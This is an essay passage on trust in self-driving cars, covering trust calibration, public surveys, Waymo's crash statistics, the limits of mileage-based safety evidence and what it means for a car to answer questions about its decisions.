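# Trust in Self-Driving Cars and Other Safety-Critical AI, and Whether Being Able to Question Them Builds It

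## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness in self-driving cars

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for some or all of a journey. The industry classifies these cars by levels set by SAE, an engineering standards body. As Ma, Gomez and colleagues explain in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a Level 4 car drives itself only under certain conditions, often inside a digitally fenced area, while a Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere. The best-known Level 4 cars are robotaxis, hired cars that carry passengers with no driver on board. Companies such as Waymo and Zoox now run them in more than a dozen cities, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Many more people drive partly automated cars, which steer and brake for a driver who must keep watching the road.

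Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, now do much of the driving in these cars. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell why the car braked by reading them. One proposed remedy is to make the car queryable, meaning able to answer people's questions about its actions. Supporters hope that people will trust such a car more, and with better reason. Testing this requires care with the word "trust", because people use it for a feeling, a decision and a property of the machine.

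### How the car chooses what to do

A conventional design splits driving into stages. Perception turns the raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into something like a list: a cyclist eight metres ahead and moving left, a parked van, a red light. The planner predicts where everything on the list is heading and chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners generate a large number of candidate paths and score each one for collision risk, traffic rules and comfort. Control then converts the chosen path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

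With this design, an engineer can inspect what one stage passes to the next. If the car hits a cyclist, the recorded list shows whether perception missed the cyclist or the planner picked a bad path despite having the cyclist on its list.

An end-to-end network merges the stages. It takes in camera images and outputs a path or a set of steering and braking commands, which it learns to do from a large amount of recorded driving. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so information that a hand-designed list of objects would leave out can still affect the driving. But the network doesn't have to form a list of cyclists and vans along the way, so engineers may no longer have one to inspect. In some designs, engineers train one network as a whole but also make it output the objects it has detected, so that they can still inspect those.

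### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

The usual vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act.

They separate trust from reliance using a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver's beliefs about the car come from her own experience and what she has heard from others. Her trust rests on those beliefs and inclines her to let the car drive, but other things also affect whether she does. She may trust the system but leave it off because switching it on is a bother or because she rates her own driving higher,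 or she may distrust it but switch it on because she has too much else to do. Her behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether she trusts the system.

A car's trustworthiness is how well it does what people trust it to do, which Lee and See treat as its capability. Trust is appropriate when it matches that capability. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds what the system can do, leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust, or trust that falls short of what the system can do, leads to disuse. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

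Lee and See also sort the bases of trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A thousand uneventful miles are evidence about performance. Knowing how the car picks a gap in oncoming traffic is evidence about process, which is the kind people seek when they ask a car why it did something. Their review of research on trust between people suggests that trust with several bases holds up fairly well, while trust with only one can be fragile. This gives some support to the case for cars that people can question, though findings about trust between people may not apply to cars. The review also describes trust as what guides people when fully understanding the machine is impractical. On that account, trust partly stands in for understanding, and we shouldn't expect explanations to make it unnecessary.

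### When trust fits the car

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability with three measures.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the car and how capable it is. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, apply a strict version of this to automated driving, in which trust corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it performs.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor when a large change in capability, for better or worse, produces only a small change in trust. For example, a software update might cut a car's errors to a tenth and leave its owner only slightly more confident in it.

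Specificity is how well trust matches the particular part of the system and the particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust the car to hold its lane but not to merge. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops in fog and recovers when the fog lifts.

The average rate at which people overrule a car does not show whether they overrule it at the right times. Suppose Ana and Ben each ride through the same 200 situations in a car that would err in 20 of them, and each overrules the car 20 times. Ana overrules it in 18 of the 20 situations where it would err. Ben does so in only 2, which is how many he would catch on average if he picked 20 of the 200 situations at random.

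| | Ana | Ben | Someone who never overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the person let the car act | 180 | 180 | 200 |
| Car's errors caught | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Needless interventions | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 196 | 164 | 180 |

Ana and Ben rely on the car to exactly the same degree, 90% of the time, and the car is right 90% of the time. Judged by averages, both look perfectly calibrated. Only Ana is relying appropriately. Ben lacks temporal specificity, and if every decision counted equally he would do better to keep his hands in his lap. (They don't count equally. Missing an error can kill someone, whereas a needless intervention usually costs a jolt, so Ben's 2 catches might still be worth his 18 false alarms.)

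If we persuade Ana to trust the car completely, she stops intervening, and the errors that get past her rise from 2 to 20. A study that reports only that people relied on a car more, or felt better about it, doesn't show whether they let more errors through, as Ana did, or fewer.

Trust itself is hard to measure. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) had 31 people take two automated drives in a simulator, each lasting 11 to 12 minutes. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after events such as a pedestrian crossing or a truck overtaking, while sensors recorded their heart rate, gaze and facial expression. Such ratings catch changes that a questionnaire after the drive would miss. Sensors can record bodily signals continuously, but these signals are hard to interpret because they vary considerably between people. Behaviour such as grabbing the wheel seems to be the most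 direct evidence of distrust, but Bhalla and colleagues caution that overload or past experience can also cause it.

### Who has to decide, and when

The driver of a partly automated car faces Ana and Ben's problem on every trip. She remains responsible, and she decides from moment to moment whether to leave the system on and how closely to watch it. If she trusts it too much, she may look at her phone. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that in a 2023 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car without supervision. In the same survey, the share who were afraid of fully self-driving cars rose from 55% to 68%. The public as a whole can evidently overtrust partly automated cars while distrusting fully self-driving ones.

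A safety driver is a trained person at the wheel of a test vehicle who takes over when it makes a mistake. The decision is the same in form, but a safety driver assumes the car will make mistakes, and a needless takeover does little harm beyond spoiling a test run. The job gets harder as the car improves, because hours pass with nothing to catch.

A robotaxi passenger mostly decides whether to rely on the car before the ride. Once inside, she may be able to call a support line or ask the car to pull over, but she cannot take the wheel, so moment-to-moment judgement like Ana's is of little use to her. Her choice to get in should instead fit the car's record on that sort of road in that sort of weather. Some people do take the weather into account. When YouGov polled 1,000 British adults in October 2025, 22% said they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, 12% in any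 conditions, and 59% in none.

Passengers who cannot drive may approach this choice differently. Ma and colleagues took 16 blind and low-vision people out in a van whose human driver stayed silent to simulate an automated ride. The participants began with high "faith" in the technology but wanted information during the ride before that faith could become trust. In the older research that Lee and See review, faith comes last, after trial and error and then understanding. None of the 16 held a driving licence, and most depended on buses, partners or support workers, which may help explain the reversed order. Because the study involved so few people, all of them volunteers, its evidence is only suggestive.

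### How far the public trusts self-driving cars

In AAA's January 2025 survey of 888 American drivers, 13% said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). AAA states a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the rise is weak evidence of any change. *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025) adds that 61% were afraid, down from 66%, which leaves 26% unsure. AAA also asked about robotaxis, and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one. The other 47% did not rule it out, far more than the 13% who expressed trust, so people may be willing to use something they would not say they trust.

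Two larger surveys from early 2026 agree closely. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults. In it, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. The last two groups total 23%, compared with 24.7% of the 8,567 adults in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* who were somewhat or very comfortable riding alone. Both surveys asked about comfort, which is related to trust but not the same thing.

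Living near a driverless ride service does not seem to be enough to make people trust the cars. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, which ran until May, most remained sceptical of the cars' safety and only 5% reported using a driverless ride service (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

Pedestrians and people in other cars never chose to rely on self-driving cars. A poll commissioned by the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, published as *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found that 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its figures need some caution. In the same poll, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Lee and See similarly observe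 that people trust engineers because of the training and regulation behind them, not because they have checked any particular engineer's work.

The widest gap in these findings is between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, who also count people who are "somewhat comfortable", find nearly 72% of past riders comfortable, compared with 21% of others. But past riders are just as likely as others to want the ability to take manual control.

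Neither survey can show that riding creates trust, because neither followed anyone from before a first ride to after it, and people who ride already differ from those who don't in age and education. Batur and Pendyala report that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 have ridden, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older, and 18.1% of people with graduate degrees, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. Younger and more educated people are also more comfortable with the cars in general.

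The best evidence for a real change in riders' views comes from an autumn 2026 survey by Cox Automotive, an industry firm. Marketplace reported that 83% of riders in the survey said their view had improved after riding. That figure relies on people's own recollection, and the sample may be unusual. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that Cox found 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi, compared with 5% and 7% in the two large surveys a few months earlier. Still, riding seems likely to have some effect, since a pleasant first trip ought to calm people down.

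People can learn about late braking and awkward turns from their own rides, but almost nothing about the risk of rare disasters, so a few good rides may not justify more trust. If one robotaxi service had a serious crash every 10,000 rides and another had one every million, a customer taking ten rides would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no crash with the first and a 99.999% chance with the second. Almost all customers of both services would come away with the same good impression.

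## Why inscrutable systems are hard to trust when failures can kill

A few uneventful rides tell a passenger almost nothing about rare disasters, so she needs some other reason to trust the car. She could look at the record of the whole fleet, which covers far more miles than she will ever ride, or she could find out how the car makes its decisions. People who worry about neural networks think that neither will help her enough. Their argument goes like this:

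1. Nobody should stake a life on a system without evidence of how it will behave in situations it has yet to meet.
2. That evidence comes either from the system's record or from understanding how it decides.
3. A record cannot settle how often a system will fail in rare and grave ways, especially in new conditions or after a software change.
4. Nobody can understand how an inscrutable system decides.
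5. So trust in an inscrutable system has poor support.

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* argues that trust depends on being able to anticipate what others will do, and that nobody can look inside a network to see why it hit a child instead of swerving. Intelligence analysts had a similar worry. Jason Matheny of IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, used to ask them whether they would use an AI model that forecast weapons tests and disease outbreaks. According to Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, they were keen only if they could explain the model to someone like the secretary of defense. They did not want to suspect that it was wrong without knowing why or how.

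Plenty of people would get into a robotaxi with no evidence that it is safe. The argument is about whether they have good reason to trust it. Evidence of safety also has to compare the car with the alternatives, because someone who turns down a robotaxi still has to get home, often in a car with a human driver.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A car can be opaque because its maker withholds information about it, and a law that compelled disclosure would fix that. In 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to spot a truck in Florida, and the crash killed the driver. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* pointed out at the time that Tesla had not disclosed precisely how Autopilot worked. Tesla remains secretive, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* notes that it heavily redacts the crash reports it files with the federal government.

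If a company disclosed its car's software, that by itself would not help most passengers and judges, who lack the training to understand it, but an expert could explain some of it to them. The explanation would have to suit the listener. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, told Scientific American that an elderly person needs to understand different things about her care robot than a safety tester or a lawyer does.

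Scale is a harder problem. The engineers who built a network can print out every number in it and record every calculation, and they may still not know why the car braked, because what the network has learned is spread over a huge number of connections. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, says that a fully honest explanation would trace the firing of every node (the network's basic computing unit), and that no human could interpret the result. A system that is opaque because of its scale is inscrutable in the strict sense, because even full access to it doesn't make it understandable.

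A self-driving system can be hard to understand because information about it is withheld or because its neural network is hard to interpret, and it's easy to blame the wrong cause. A disclosure law could reveal what was redacted from a crash report, but understanding the billion numbers in the network would still require advances in the science of neural networks.

### A network that steered by the grass

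Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into the problem of scale in 1991 with a network that was tiny by today's standards. Pomerleau drove a Humvee through city streets while the network learned to match his steering using images from a camera. After a few minutes, he would let it drive. This worked well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel.

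Back in the lab, he could not find the fault by looking at what the network had stored, so he showed it many different images and watched how it responded. Eventually he discovered that it had been using the grass at the side of the road to work out the road's direction, which is why it went wrong at the bridge.

On the roads where Pomerleau trained the network, following the grass and following the road led to much the same steering, so its record up to the bridge would have looked just like that of a network that had learned to recognise roads. Another thousand miles between grassy verges would have added no evidence about how it would handle bridges. But anyone who knew that the network was following the grass could have predicted trouble at the bridge, and wherever else the grass ran out. The best reason to want understanding as well as a record is that we can use it to predict how a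 system will behave in situations the record doesn't cover.

The same story suggests that premise 4 is too strong, because Pomerleau did work out what his network was doing. But he did so by experiment, and only after a near-crash had given him something to look for. MIT Technology Review likewise describes finding the image feature behind a network's mistake as hard but not impossible. A more defensible premise is that people can't count on understanding an inscrutable system before it fails.

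Pomerleau's network drove a research vehicle, and he was there to take the wheel. By 2016 deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had reached ordinary cars. The Israeli supplier MobileEye sold carmakers software that used deep learning to recognise vehicles, lane markings and signs. That year, researchers at Nvidia, a chipmaker that supplies the car industry, demonstrated a vehicle that relied entirely on deep learning.

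The Nvidia car added to the worry because it used an end-to-end network, which may not produce a list of detected objects that investigators could check after a crash. Karl Iagnemma, the founder of the self-driving taxi company nuTonomy, said such a system would be difficult to interrogate and called its output "a fairly inscrutable function". In the same article, he also warned against concluding from a single accident that the technology's developers had been reckless.

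### How many miles would be enough

If a system is hard to understand, perhaps a long enough track record could replace understanding. In their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that record would have to be.

Suppose that a car has the same small chance *p* of killing someone in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives *n* miles without killing anyone is then

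$$(1-p)^n$$

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars with the same death rate would still have about a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. Driving that far without a death is therefore weak evidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock ask for 95% confidence, which means a distance so long that a car this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death. Setting the expression above equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

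$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. That is roughly three times the average distance between deaths, 92 million miles, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Injuries are much more common, so the same calculation for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles.

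The 275 million figure is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two deaths about 578 million. Even then, the test shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is better. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. They conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

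*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation and similar ones rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when the number of crashes is small. This has little effect on the 11 billion figure, since a car that is 20% better would still kill about 99 people over that distance, enough for the bell curve to work reasonably well. It matters much more for a car that is far safer than human drivers. For a car with a fifth of the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a car that caused no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation shows that after 578 million miles the car would have an 87% chance of passing the test, which allows at most two deaths. So showing that a much safer car is better than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions.

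The human death rate that self-driving cars are measured against also changes. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, and it was about 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, a robotaxi company would need to drive 224 million miles without a death to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, about 50 million fewer than at a rate of 1.1.

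### What Waymo's record settles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to its public data hub. That is close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars kill no more often than human drivers.

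One difficulty is deciding which deaths to count. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's published figures stop in June and don't cover Dallas, so they don't include the crash. Some cars in a large fleet are bound to be in fatal crashes that other people cause. Counting every such death makes the fleet look worse than it should beside the national rate, which counts each death once no matter how many vehicles were in the crash. We could leave out deaths that weren't the robotaxi's fault, but then someone has to decide who was at fault for each one.

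The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a city taxi because it covers rural highways, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. The company does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in their rate. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a firm comparison.

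Waymo has much more data on injuries. The table gives its rates and those of human drivers, with approximate crash counts calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
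| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and are weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, which favours Waymo, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer.

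The gap in serious crashes looks too wide for chance to explain, though Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and leaves out cases where it can't get one, so it may have missed a few. Three more would double its rate and still leave it about 90% below the human one. Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

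The comparison group includes drunk drivers, sleepy drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that partly deals with this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for the newest human-driven cars. The study found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. No one has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive.

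All these results come from Waymo or its partners. The best independent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and, according to Streetsblog USA (2026), 81% fewer crashes that caused injury. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

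The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was higher than the human rate. Streetsblog USA suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency over which crashes count as reportable. The Drive considered the limits of the data the study's real lesson.

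*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyses the crash reports that all American operators of automated cars must file with the federal government. About 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison involved an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. But just over half of the driverless cars were empty, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbag crashes are down by just as much, even though airbags also go off in empty cars. This is a good reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, and cities do benefit when empty cars injure nobody. But the 82% reduction in injury crashes probably overstates how much safer a passenger is,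 because it includes empty cars.

Another weakness of the federal reports is that the operators write the descriptions of what happened. Jang had a language model work out from these descriptions which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only 7. The descriptions might well mislead a human reader in the same way.

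That is a reason for some caution about Understanding AI's reading of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half the time while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Even if operators slant their accounts, they are unlikely to have made up that many rear-end collisions. The reporters found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might be partly to blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

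Waymo's safety record is a problem for the argument that inscrutable systems are hard to trust. Someone who takes a Waymo across Phoenix has good evidence that it is less likely than a human driver to be in a crash that injures anyone, even if nobody understands the network. A long record is enough to justify trust when the harms are common and the conditions are familiar.

### New conditions and new software

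In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, although that car was not qualified to drive on freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 100 feet past the entrance ramp, and stayed there. Four vehicles drove around it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to pass it too and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

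The car's record on city streets did not predict how it would behave on a freeway. Waymo's statistics also leave out the crash, because the hub counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo. Waymo has a fair reason for this rule, since police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles. But this way of counting will often miss the mistake of stopping in the wrong place, which Understanding AI considers Waymo's main weakness.

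Some dangerous behaviour causes no crash for a long time. Federal agencies have investigated Waymo's cars for illegally passing school buses, with about 20 cases reported in Austin, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian news report from early 2026. A car could do this many times, and keep a low crash rate, before a child stepped out from in front of the bus.

Some kinds of driving are also almost absent from Waymo's record. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Its five cities get hardly any snow. The record doesn't show whether other companies' robotaxis are safe, because they run on different software.

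The same could be true of Waymo's next software release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes nothing changes while the miles add up, which is normally false. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It says that splitting them by release would leave too little data for each one, and that safety researchers commonly pool data, even across manufacturers. Both points are true, but they don't show that the latest release is as safe as its predecessors were on average.

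Even at Waymo's recent pace, a bad software release could go unnoticed for weeks. Quartz gives just over 220 million miles up to March 2026, which implies about 17 million miles a month since then. If the company released software ten times as deadly as human drivers were in 2013, there would still be about a 16% chance that nobody died in the first month. Injuries would give a faster warning. Waymo's cars are normally in about 11 injury crashes a month at this pace, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out within a month or two. The danger is software that drives as well as ever in ordinary traffic but fails badly in some rare situation, as Pomerleau's network did at the bridge.

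One contributor to the mailing list suggests a more realistic way to use driving records. Nobody builds a self-driving car without taking precautions, so we should ask how much the miles add to the confidence we already had. Suppose a new release is either very good, with a tenth of the human death rate, or bad, with three times the human rate. If earlier evidence left a 10% chance that it was bad, 100 million miles without a death would lower that to about 0.5%. If earlier evidence left a 50% chance, the same 100 million miles would lower it to only 4%, which is more than eight times as high.

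In this case, what we know about how the car makes decisions affects how strongly the miles it has driven count as evidence that it is safe. Premise 2 instead treats the driving record and an understanding of the system as separate routes to trust.

The premise also leaves out other evidence. Waymo approves each release through a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, but the simulations do bear on deaths, for which the road record has the least data. A passenger who can't judge such evidence may rely on inspectors who can. But engineers have to think of the situations to test, and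 someone testing Pomerleau's network would have needed to think of a bridge.

So the argument's conclusion is too broad. Trust in an inscrutable car can be well supported for the kind of driving it has done extensively. For other driving, not understanding how the car works weakens the case for trusting it, and testing only partly makes up for that.

### Drivers and medicines that nobody can explain

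One objection is that people regularly stake their lives on things they don't understand. The research company Galois points out in a blog post that a driving examiner issues a licence without examining the reasons for the candidate's decisions. The candidate only has to show that she can do the right thing in various situations. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Scientific American, notes that people constantly rely on their brains without knowing how they work.

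But a driving test is short, and it would be very weak evidence if the examiner didn't also know that the candidate is human. A person who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat, and she won't lose track of the road because the grass has ended. She may drive too fast, or drunk, or while looking at her phone, but these failures are familiar, and laws and road designs take account of them. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and that record is some evidence of how a new driver will behave because she resembles the people who made it, but it isn't evidence of how a new network will behave.

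Researchers have found that neural networks can make mistakes very unlike human ones. In 2014 Jeff Clune's team at the University of Wyoming showed that a network could mistake black and yellow stripes for a school bus. Galois describes how another team painted a model turtle so that Google's image classifier almost always took it for a rifle, whatever the angle. Because of such failures, passing a human driving test is weaker evidence that a network can drive safely than that a person can. These examples are old, and researchers designed them to fool the networks, so they don't show how often a modern robotaxi makes a bizarre mistake in traffic. Waymo's crash record suggests that it rarely does.

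A fault in a robotaxi's software can be in every car in the fleet, whereas one driver's mistaken belief that she may pass a stopped school bus doesn't spread to other drivers. But once engineers find the fault, they can correct it in every car at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

Galois thinks people value human drivers mainly because they can be taught. An instructor can tell a learner that a pedestrian on a crossing means danger and expect her to apply this to every crossing, because the two of them share the concepts involved. Pomerleau could not tell his network to ignore the grass in this way. He could have shown it roads without grass, but he would then have had to test whether it had picked up some other accidental cue.

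Another reply is that people can be punished, but that doesn't clearly favour trusting them over robotaxis. A driver who might lose her licence or go to prison has a reason to be careful. A network doesn't, but the company behind it does. IIHS recalls that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, later dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Those two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes, and few human drivers face consequences on that scale.

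Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Joel Dudley of Mount Sinai hospital in New York helped build Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses from medical records. He told Scientific American that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes", and he wasn't much troubled by the network's opacity as long as clinical trials showed it to be safe.

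This does show that a good enough record can justify trust without understanding. But a clinical trial is better evidence than miles on the road. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison group, so the two groups differ only by chance, and the drug sold in pharmacies is the same molecule they tested. A robotaxi company, however, picks the roads its cars drive on and keeps changing the software.

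The arithmetic of rare deaths is the same for drug trials as for robotaxis. By the shortcut above, ruling out a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no such death. Most trials are far smaller, so doctors keep watching for harm after a drug goes on sale. They are also wary of giving it to groups the trials left out, such as pregnant women, and knowing how the drug works helps a lot in those cases. A patient also usually takes the risk for her own benefit, whereas a pedestrian has no say in whether a robotaxi drives past her.

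A human driver can at least be asked after a crash why she braked. Her answer may be wrong even if she is sincere, since people often misreport their own reasons, but it gives others something to check. If she says a dog ran out, a camera may show whether there was one. Investigators can't put her back in the same moment without the dog to see whether she would have braked anyway. If a car has stored its sensor data and the exact version of its software, engineers could try rerunning the moment without the dog, so in this respect an inscrutable machine might be easier to question than a person.

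## What it means for a system to be queryable

A system is queryable if it can answer questions a person chooses to ask about its actions, including why it did something, why it didn't do something else, and what it would have done if things had been different. A passenger whose robotaxi has just braked hard would rather ask it why than wait a long time for engineers to rerun the recorded drive with the car's software. The answer has to depend on what she asks, because the car's designers can't know in advance what will puzzle her.

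A display doesn't meet this definition, because its designers decided beforehand what it would show. In *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a talk she gave as a doctoral student at MIT, Gilpin gives the example of the check-engine light, which means only that something might be wrong. When a loose antifreeze cap made her car overheat on the way to university, she could tell only that it was hot and leaking and had a flat tyre.

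A log records what happened, but its readers have to interpret it. The parts of an ordinary car exchange messages over an internal network called a CAN bus, and each line of the network's log has a time, a code and some numbers. In the Toyota Prius log that Gilpin's group simulated, the code B1 stands for the front wheels, and the numbers after it give their speed. Carmakers don't publish these codes, which differ for every make and model, so the group had to reverse-engineer them. Even someone who has decoded the whole log has to work out for herself when the driver braked.

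The same goes for a program that people can read. If a car followed 200 written driving rules, a patient passenger could find the one that made it stop, but she would have to search for it herself.

A one-off explanation comes closer. A car might announce that it is braking for a pedestrian each time it does so, and the announcement might well be true. But it doesn't help a passenger who saw the pedestrian and wants to know why the car didn't brake sooner.

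### What counts as an answer

A system's reply counts as an answer only if it bears on the question. If a passenger asks why her car slowed down, "Cars usually slow down here" doesn't tell her. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences, and reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they also learn what causes the pattern.

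An answer also has to be faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the decision. Anyone trying to find out why a car made a mistake needs this kind of answer. An answer can describe the street accurately without being faithful. If a car brakes because its software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, and misses a real pedestrian stepping off the kerb, "There was a pedestrian" is true but doesn't explain why the car braked. If the street had been empty, "I detected a pedestrian" would still have been faithful, because the false detection caused the braking.

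To test whether an answer is faithful, we need to know what makes something a cause. Miller recommends a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which he summarises informally. A set of events caused an outcome if

1. the events and the outcome all happened,
2. the outcome would not have happened if those events had been different, and
3. the set includes nothing irrelevant.

If a car stops on a wet road with a red light ahead and a cyclist crossing in front, and either alone would have stopped it, a tester who changes only one thing at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The car still stops when she changes the light to green, and it still stops when she restores the red light and removes the cyclist. By Miller's summary, the cause is the light and the cyclist together, because the car would have driven on if the light had been green and the cyclist absent. If the car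 would have stopped on a dry road too, the wet road is irrelevant.

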